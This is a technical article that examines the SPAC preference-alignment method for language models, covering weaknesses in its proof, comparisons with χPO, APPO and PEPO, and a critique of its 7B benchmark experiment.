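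Correcting for the reuse of data weakens the bound more. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality to show that an average over n prompts is close to its expectation. The inequality requires that the function being averaged not depend on those prompts, but π_t depends on them through the t − 1 earlier critics, which were all fitted on the same data. Sampling new responses from π_t doesn't remove this dependence, because the prompts are the same. The simplest fix is to make the inequality hold simultaneously for every policy the algorithm could have reached. With |𝓕| possible critics per round, there are up to |𝓕|^(t−1) such policies, and the theorem's second term becomes R√(T log(|𝓕|/δ)/n).

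More rounds now reduce the optimization error but increase the data error. With the best number of rounds, the total error shrinks like n^(−1/4) instead of n^(−1/2), so halving it takes about 16 times as much data instead of 4. This slower rate comes from one method of proof, and a sharper argument might improve it. The additional data need no labels, since only the prompts cause the problem. Using fresh prompts in every round would also remove the dependence, as the experiment did by giving each round its own third of the data.

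### Must the policy class contain every update?

In the February 2025 revision of their paper, Huang and colleagues raise a different objection, this one to the practical form of SPAC. Tengyang Xie co-wrote both that paper and the SPAC paper.

The pessimism step requires the true reward r* to be among the rewards the critic can choose in every round. SPAC-T's fixed class 𝓕 ensures this, but in practical SPAC the set of available rewards changes with the current policy π_t. For r* to be in that set, the policy class Π must contain the policy obtained by multiplying π_t by e^(r*/η) and renormalizing. Huang and colleagues conclude that Π must be able to express r* as a log-ratio relative to every policy in Π, and they call this a non-standard assumption.

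This condition is demanding because a class that contains one policy must also contain every policy reached by repeatedly multiplying it by e^(r*/η). Unless r* gives all responses to a prompt the same reward, this produces infinitely many different policies, and the log-ratios between them grow without limit. The theorem assumes a finite class with bounded log-ratios, which cannot satisfy the condition in full. It would be enough for the condition to hold for the T policies that the algorithm visits, and a large network may come close to this. But Theorem 1 is best read as a result about SPAC-T with exact policy updates, and it applies to the practical loss only to the extent that the network can represent those updates.

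Huang and colleagues also object to the number of rounds. SPAC takes roughly 1/ε² rounds to reach accuracy ε, and each round is a training run on a DPO-like loss.

Their own method, χ²-Preference Optimization (χPO), needs one run. It changes DPO's loss by replacing the logarithm of the ratio z = π/π_ref with

$$\phi(z)=z+\log z,$$

and it clips the resulting difference in implicit reward to a fixed range. The added z corresponds to a penalty on the χ²-divergence, which is, up to constants, the average of π/π_ref over the policy's own responses. That average is also a measure of how poorly the data cover the policy, so the penalty grows in step with the uncertainty. The logarithm stays because the χ² penalty alone can push some probabilities to exactly zero, and then one can no longer read the reward off the policy.

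If rewards range from 0 to R_max, the best policy under χPO's penalty can multiply a response's probability by a factor of order 1 + R_max/β. Under the KL penalty, the factor can be e^(R_max/β). For R_max = 1 and β = 0.1, these factors are about 11 and 22,000. In the four-response example, with the same wrong reward and β = 0.1, χPO puts 26% of its probability on C, while DPO puts 94% there. χPO earns 0.36, compared with 0.03 for DPO.

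For a well-chosen β, Huang and colleagues prove that

$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;V_{\max}\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{\mathcal C^{\pi^\star}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},\qquad \mathcal C^{\pi}=\mathbb E_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right],$$

where J is expected true reward. No T appears. The class must contain one particular policy, the optimum under the combined penalty, which is far less than SPAC's condition. The best β depends on coverage that nobody knows. A choice that ignores it costs an additional factor of √𝒞.

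χPO has a strong-looking assumption of its own. No policy in the class may have implicit rewards that differ by more than V_max, which in effect caps π/π_ref at about V_max/β for all of them. That resembles all-policy concentrability. Huang and colleagues reply that their target policy already respects a cap of this size, so one can discard every policy that breaks it without losing the target. DPO's target can exceed any such cap exponentially. Their coverage measure is also coarser than 𝕮: for "always answer A" it is 2, where 𝕮 is 0. They acknowledge that some earlier methods have tighter measures that seem out of reach for their technique.

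### Other ways to play the game

Adding a supervised loss to DPO, which rewards the model for keeping π_ref's responses likely, looks like an even simpler form of pessimism. It comes from almost the same game as SPAC's:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{r}\Big\{\alpha\big(\mathbb E_\pi[r]-\mathbb E_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)+\mathrm{Misfit}(r)\Big\}.$$

If the order is swapped so that the reward is chosen first, the policy's best response is DPO's closed-form solution π_r. The terms in brackets then reduce to −β times the average of log(π_r/π_ref) over responses from π_ref, which is a supervised loss on those responses, up to a constant. Misfit(r) becomes the DPO loss.

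The swap is valid if the class of reward functions is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two candidates is also a candidate. Networks of a fixed size don't have this property. In the four-response example, if the average of r₁ and r₂ were available, the reward player would choose it, B and C would each have a reward of 0.5, and the policy would gain nothing by favoring either. With only r₁ and r₂ available, the reward player picks one of them, and the policy favors whichever of B and C it scores higher. Huang and colleagues extend this example to two prompts and prove that, with probability at least 6%, DPO with the supervised loss falls short by at least 1/16 for every β up to 1/(2 log n), whatever the weight α. For larger β, the shortfall can still shrink as slowly as 1/log n. SPAC-T avoids this failure without convexity because its critic always responds to the policy and its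 output is a mixture over many rounds, though running those rounds takes a lot of computation.

Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use the same game with a different penalty. Their method, APPO, is for tasks with many steps. It first fits a reward r̂ by maximum likelihood, then penalizes the critic for the average absolute difference between its reward gaps and those of r̂. They warn that a likelihood penalty without a multiplier gives no guarantee. The warning doesn't apply to SPAC, which has a multiplier λ, but λ must grow with √n. Misfit is roughly quadratic near its minimum, so small errors add almost nothing to the critic's penalty unless λ is large. An absolute difference penalizes small errors more strongly, and APPO's multiplier only has to exceed a fixed coverage constant.

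Reusing data also weakens APPO's guarantee. Its bound contains a term of order √(T/N), where N is the number of unlabeled pairs of trajectories (recorded sequences of states and actions). The repaired SPAC bound depends on T in the same way. Reaching accuracy ε takes on the order of 1/ε² labeled comparisons but 1/ε⁴ unlabeled pairs. When Kang and Oh instead allow the algorithm to collect new trajectories in every round, T appears only inside a logarithm. They also assume that the class of value functions contains the true value function of every policy under every candidate reward, which is similar to the condition that Huang and colleagues criticize in SPAC.

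## The experiment on a 7B model and its distance from the theory

Ji and colleagues tested SPAC on one model, mistral-7b-sft-beta, which has 7 billion parameters and had already been fine-tuned on example conversations. The preferences came from UltraFeedback Binarized, a public set of about 60,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4. They split the data into three parts of 20,000, one per round. Each round made two passes over its part with 32 examples per update, for a total of 1,250 updates. They set λ to 1 and η to 0.1 (they list it as β, as in DPO) and used a single random seed.

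For comparison, they trained the same base model with DPO for two passes over all 60,000 comparisons, and with SPIN for three rounds, using the chosen responses as its examples. They also scored Zephyr-7B-beta, a public model already trained from the same base with DPO on UltraFeedback.

### A log-sigmoid around the critic

The theorem calls for a λ that grows with √n, and Ji and colleagues warn that so large a weight can make training numerically unstable. They kept λ small and weakened the advantage term instead, by putting it inside a log-sigmoid. With h = η log(π/π_t) as before, and y for the response that the model wrote itself, each round solves

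$$\pi_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\pi}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big\{-\log\sigma\Big(\tfrac12\big[h(x_i,y_i^+)+h(x_i,y_i^-)\big]-h(x_i,y_i)\Big)-\lambda\log\sigma\big(h(x_i,y_i^+)-h(x_i,y_i^-)\big)\Big\}.$$

A round starts with π equal to π_t, so every h is 0, each term is −log σ(0) = 0.693, and the loss is 1.386. Suppose that training then raises the log-probability of the chosen response by 10, lowers that of the rejected response by 20, and lowers that of the model's own response by 25. (Responses can run to hundreds of tokens, so the change per token is small.) The three values of h are 1, −2 and −2.5, which gives

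- a critic margin of ½(1 − 2) + 2.5 = 2, and a loss of −log σ(2) = 0.127;
- a preference margin of 1 + 2 = 3, and a loss of −log σ(3) = 0.049.

The total is 0.176. If the log-probability of the model's own response fell by another 100, the new critic term could fall by at most 0.127, whereas the original linear term would fall by 10.

The change also makes λ = 1 act like a larger value. When the critic margin is m, the log-sigmoid divides the critic's push by 1 + e^m, which affects the balance between the terms in the same way as multiplying λ by 1 + e^m. The effective λ is therefore 2 at the start of a round, 8.4 at a margin of 2, and √20,000, or about 141, at a margin of 4.9. This supports Ji and colleagues' claim that the log-sigmoid stands in for a large λ, but only for examples where the critic already has a wide margin.

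### The scores

They scored the models on the six tasks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by Hugging Face. ARC has school science questions, MMLU covers many academic subjects, and GSM8k has grade-school math problems. HellaSwag tests whether a model can identify the most likely continuation of a passage, Winogrande tests whether it can tell what a word in a sentence refers to, and TruthfulQA tests whether it repeats common misconceptions.

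| Task | Base model | Zephyr-7B-beta | DPO | SPIN, round 1 | SPIN, round 2 | SPIN, round 3 | SPAC, round 1 | SPAC, round 2 | SPAC, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 58.11 | 63.40 | 62.20 | 59.98 | 58.87 | 57.59 | 62.20 | 64.33 | 65.10 |
| HellaSwag | 82.15 | 84.34 | 84.65 | 82.48 | 81.58 | 81.72 | 83.57 | 84.46 | 85.09 |
| MMLU | 59.78 | 59.77 | 60.22 | 58.87 | 59.33 | 57.75 | 60.91 | 60.13 | 60.18 |
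| TruthfulQA | 43.03 | 55.14 | 49.52 | 57.66 | 54.49 | 53.97 | 54.43 | 55.54 | 55.78 |
| Winogrande | 77.90 | 77.58 | 79.08 | 78.14 | 78.45 | 77.51 | 78.53 | 80.11 | 79.79 |
| GSM8k | 39.65 | 33.51 | 36.01 | 38.97 | 41.24 | 34.87 | 38.67 | 41.55 | 40.86 |
| Average | 60.10 | 62.29 | 61.95 | 62.68 | 62.34 | 60.57 | 63.05 | 64.35 | 64.47 |

SPAC gained 4.37 points on average, and nearly half of that came from TruthfulQA, which rose by 12.75. ARC rose by 6.99, HellaSwag by 2.94, Winogrande by 1.89, GSM8k by 1.21 and MMLU by only 0.40.

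Other methods also improve on TruthfulQA. SPIN gained more than SPAC in its first round, and Zephyr, trained with standard DPO, came within a point of SPAC. In Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, DPO on UltraFeedback raised a similar Mistral model from 40.35 to 53.06 on the same test. But SPAC's lead also comes from the other five tasks, over which it gained 2.7 points, compared with 0.9 for DPO and less than 0.4 for SPIN in any round.

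The methods differ most clearly on GSM8k. DPO lost 3.6 points and Zephyr 6.1, while SPAC finished slightly ahead of the base model. The test has 1,319 problems, so a score near 40% has a standard error of about 1.3 points. SPAC's small gain could be noise, but its 4.9-point lead over DPO probably isn't. Ji and colleagues suggest that models forget some of their math during training because UltraFeedback lacks math problems, and they conjecture that pessimism limits the forgetting. Zhang and colleagues' results support the explanation for the forgetting but not the conjecture about pessimism. DPO lowered their Mistral model's GSM8k score by 6.4 points, but SLiC-HF and CPO, two other offline methods without an adversarial critic, raised it by about 5.

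The two DPO models, Zephyr and the one Ji and colleagues trained, have the same base model and data source, but their scores differ by 5.6 points on TruthfulQA and 2.5 on GSM8k. Training settings alone can apparently change scores that much, so small differences between models may not show which method is better. Ji and colleagues took their settings from the SPIN paper and did not tune them for SPAC.

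The SPAC paper interprets the small improvement in the third round, together with a loss near zero, as a sign that SPAC was close to convergence. The loss is poor evidence for this, because it starts at 1.386 in every round and gets close to zero only if the new policy moves far from π_t on the training examples. If the policy had stopped changing, the loss would have stayed at 1.386.

These scores can be compared only with other models' scores from the same period. According to Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* page, the leaderboard switched to six different tests in June 2024, the month the SPAC paper appeared. The whole project is now archived, and the Hugging Face user burtenshaw announced its retirement in March 2025.

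### Critic or repetition?

Unlike the DPO baseline, SPAC has a critic, trains on the model's own responses, and moves the reference policy forward each round. SPIN does the same but does not use the rejected responses, and its average fell after the first round, which suggests that the preference term is necessary. Nobody has run the opposite test, deleting the critic term from the loss and repeating DPO on the same three parts of the data with π_t as the reference, so it is unclear how much of SPAC's gain comes from the critic and how much from repetition. A sweep over λ would also have helped, but Ji and colleagues report only λ = 1.

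The first round is the closest to a clean comparison because it involves no repetition. After that round, SPAC led DPO by 1.1 points with a third of the data, and about three-quarters of that lead came from TruthfulQA. Training on more data also gave DPO more opportunity to forget or overoptimize. A DPO run on the same 20,000 comparisons would have settled whether the difference in data explains SPAC's lead.

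Repetition can have large effects without any pessimism. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on its own responses and varied how often they refreshed the copy of the model that wrote them. On AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares answers to everyday requests, the win rate was 27.3% before training. It rose to 53.2% when all the responses came from the original model, and to 81.6% when the copy was refreshed every 10 updates. However, a separate reward model ranked every new batch of responses. SPAC gets no such rankings, so repetition should help it less.

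Zhang and colleagues studied a case closer to SPAC's, in which all the preference information comes from one fixed data set. They compared ordinary DPO with iterative DPO, which first fits a separate reward model to the recorded comparisons and then trains the policy over three rounds. In each round, the policy generates eight responses to each prompt, the reward model picks the best and the worst, and DPO trains on that pair. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model and a "golden" reward model as the judge, the average win rate was 63.3% for DPO and 72.7% for iterative DPO.

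They trace part of this gap to the separate reward model. It matched the true preference probabilities better than DPO's implicit reward did, and was better at picking out the best and worst of several responses, although both started from the same model and used the same data. When they randomly flipped labels, only the implicit model could memorize the flips. Their method, DP3O, trains DPO partly on the separate model's probabilities in place of hard labels and generates no new responses. It reached 68.0%, which closes half the gap. It did worse with an implicit reward model as the teacher.

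This is awkward for SPAC because its change of variables saves memory by folding the reward model into the policy. Doing so may reduce accuracy, but we can't tell how much at SPAC's scale from an experiment with 4,700 training prompts and a small model. Another of their results is more favorable to pessimism. With 45% of the labels flipped, iterative DPO fell to 11.3%, far below ordinary DPO's 37.6%, because each round trained on the reward model's mistakes. A pessimistic critic should help most under these conditions, but nobody has tested SPAC under them.

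The choice of tests also limits what the experiment can show about the theorem, which concerns the quality of the responses a policy generates. Five of the six tasks measure which of several given answers the model assigns the highest probability to, and only GSM8k requires it to generate a response. Ji and colleagues ran no chat evaluation and did not track true quality against training time or distance from π_ref, so the experiment does not directly measure overoptimization, the problem SPAC was meant to solve.

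### Where the run departs from the theorem

| | Theorem | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Critic term | Linear in h | Inside a log-sigmoid |
| λ | Grows as 𝕮√n | 1 |
| Rounds | About 1,000 for an error of 0.1, in the earlier example | 3 |
| Output | A mixture of all rounds' policies | Each round's policy, scored separately |
| Who wrote the responses | π_ref | Other language models |
| Labels | Random, following Bradley–Terry | The response with the higher GPT-4 score wins |

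The log-sigmoid breaks the pessimism step of the proof, which needs the critic to minimize the advantage itself plus a penalty. For small margins m, the new term is close to 0.693 − m/2, so minimizing it is nearly the same as minimizing the advantage. At large margins the term flattens out, and scoring the policy any lower barely reduces it. It is harder to judge whether λ = 1 is too small, because the coverage coefficient 𝕮 is unknown for a neural network.

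Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) describe how UltraFeedback was built in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*. Several language models, including GPT-4, wrote four responses to each prompt, and GPT-4 scored them. The best-scoring response became the chosen response, and one of the other three became the rejected response. Apart from noise in the scoring, the pair therefore determines the label. Under the Bradley–Terry model, only an infinite difference in reward makes a label certain, so the model always fits the labels better as the gap between the two fitted rewards grows.

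SPAC's proof can also apply to responses from other models, although Ji and colleagues don't make this argument. The proof uses π_ref only as the source of the recorded responses and never uses the probabilities π_ref assigns, so one can replace π_ref with the pool of models and measure coverage against the pool. The two responses in a pair would still have to be drawn independently, and they aren't when one is selected as the best of four.

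The critic plays a different role in the experiment than in the theory. Ji and colleagues report that models much stronger than the base model wrote the recorded responses, so the critic term also trains the model to imitate better models. SPIN's gain on TruthfulQA shows that imitation alone could account for much of SPAC's improvement on that benchmark.

### An ensemble in place of a critic

The mismatch is more serious for χPO, which treats a response as uncertain if it has low probability under π_ref. Barla and colleagues illustrate this with three possible responses. The best one makes up 93% of the data but has a probability of only 0.025% under π_ref, so χPO treats it as uncertain and picks a worse one, despite the ample evidence in its favor.

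Their method, PEPO, measures uncertainty by disagreement instead. It splits the comparisons into L separate parts and trains a DPO-style policy on each, with a loss that makes slightly cautious estimates of reward differences. It then combines the policies by taking the lowest probability that any of them gives to a response:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{out}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\min_{\ell\le L}\;\tilde\pi^{\ell}(y\mid x)\,e^{-\zeta^{\ell}(x)}.$$

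The offset ζ puts the policies' implicit rewards on a common scale. Suppose, ignoring the offset, that one policy gives a response a probability of 20% and another gives it 2%, while both give a second response 10%. PEPO then makes the second response five times as likely as the first. This is pointwise pessimism, and it doesn't require knowing who wrote the data. Memory use is modest because the policies share one frozen network and differ only in small sets of added weights.

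Barla and colleagues trained the same base model as Ji and colleagues on the same data set. They measured how often a Llama-3-70B judge preferred the trained model to the base model on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. DPO's win rate rose for the first few epochs and then dropped markedly, which is direct evidence of overoptimization in SPAC's setting. PEPO's win rate leveled off. The table gives each method's win rate at its best epoch, so it leaves out any later decline.

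| Model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with supervised loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |

PEPO's guarantee needs only single-policy concentrability, but it covers only the *tabular* case, in which nothing learned about one prompt or response carries over to another. The error bound grows in proportion to the number of possible responses, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about a billion two-token responses. For a single prompt with four possible responses and 95% confidence, the theory requires L = 21 parts, while the experiments worked best with two or three. Since the policies share a network, they may also all make the same mistake about an unfamiliar response, in which case their agreement is no evidence that the response is good.

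Sampling exactly from PEPO is also slow, because it involves drawing responses from one policy and rejecting most of them. Evaluation took about 80 hours on one GPU, so Barla and colleagues took the minimum token by token in their main experiments, which cut the time to about an hour and a quarter. They mention SPAC as another way to get a single-policy guarantee, one that takes more computation than DPO because the model has to keep generating new responses, but they did not include it in their comparison. No replication of the 2024 experiment appears to have been published.
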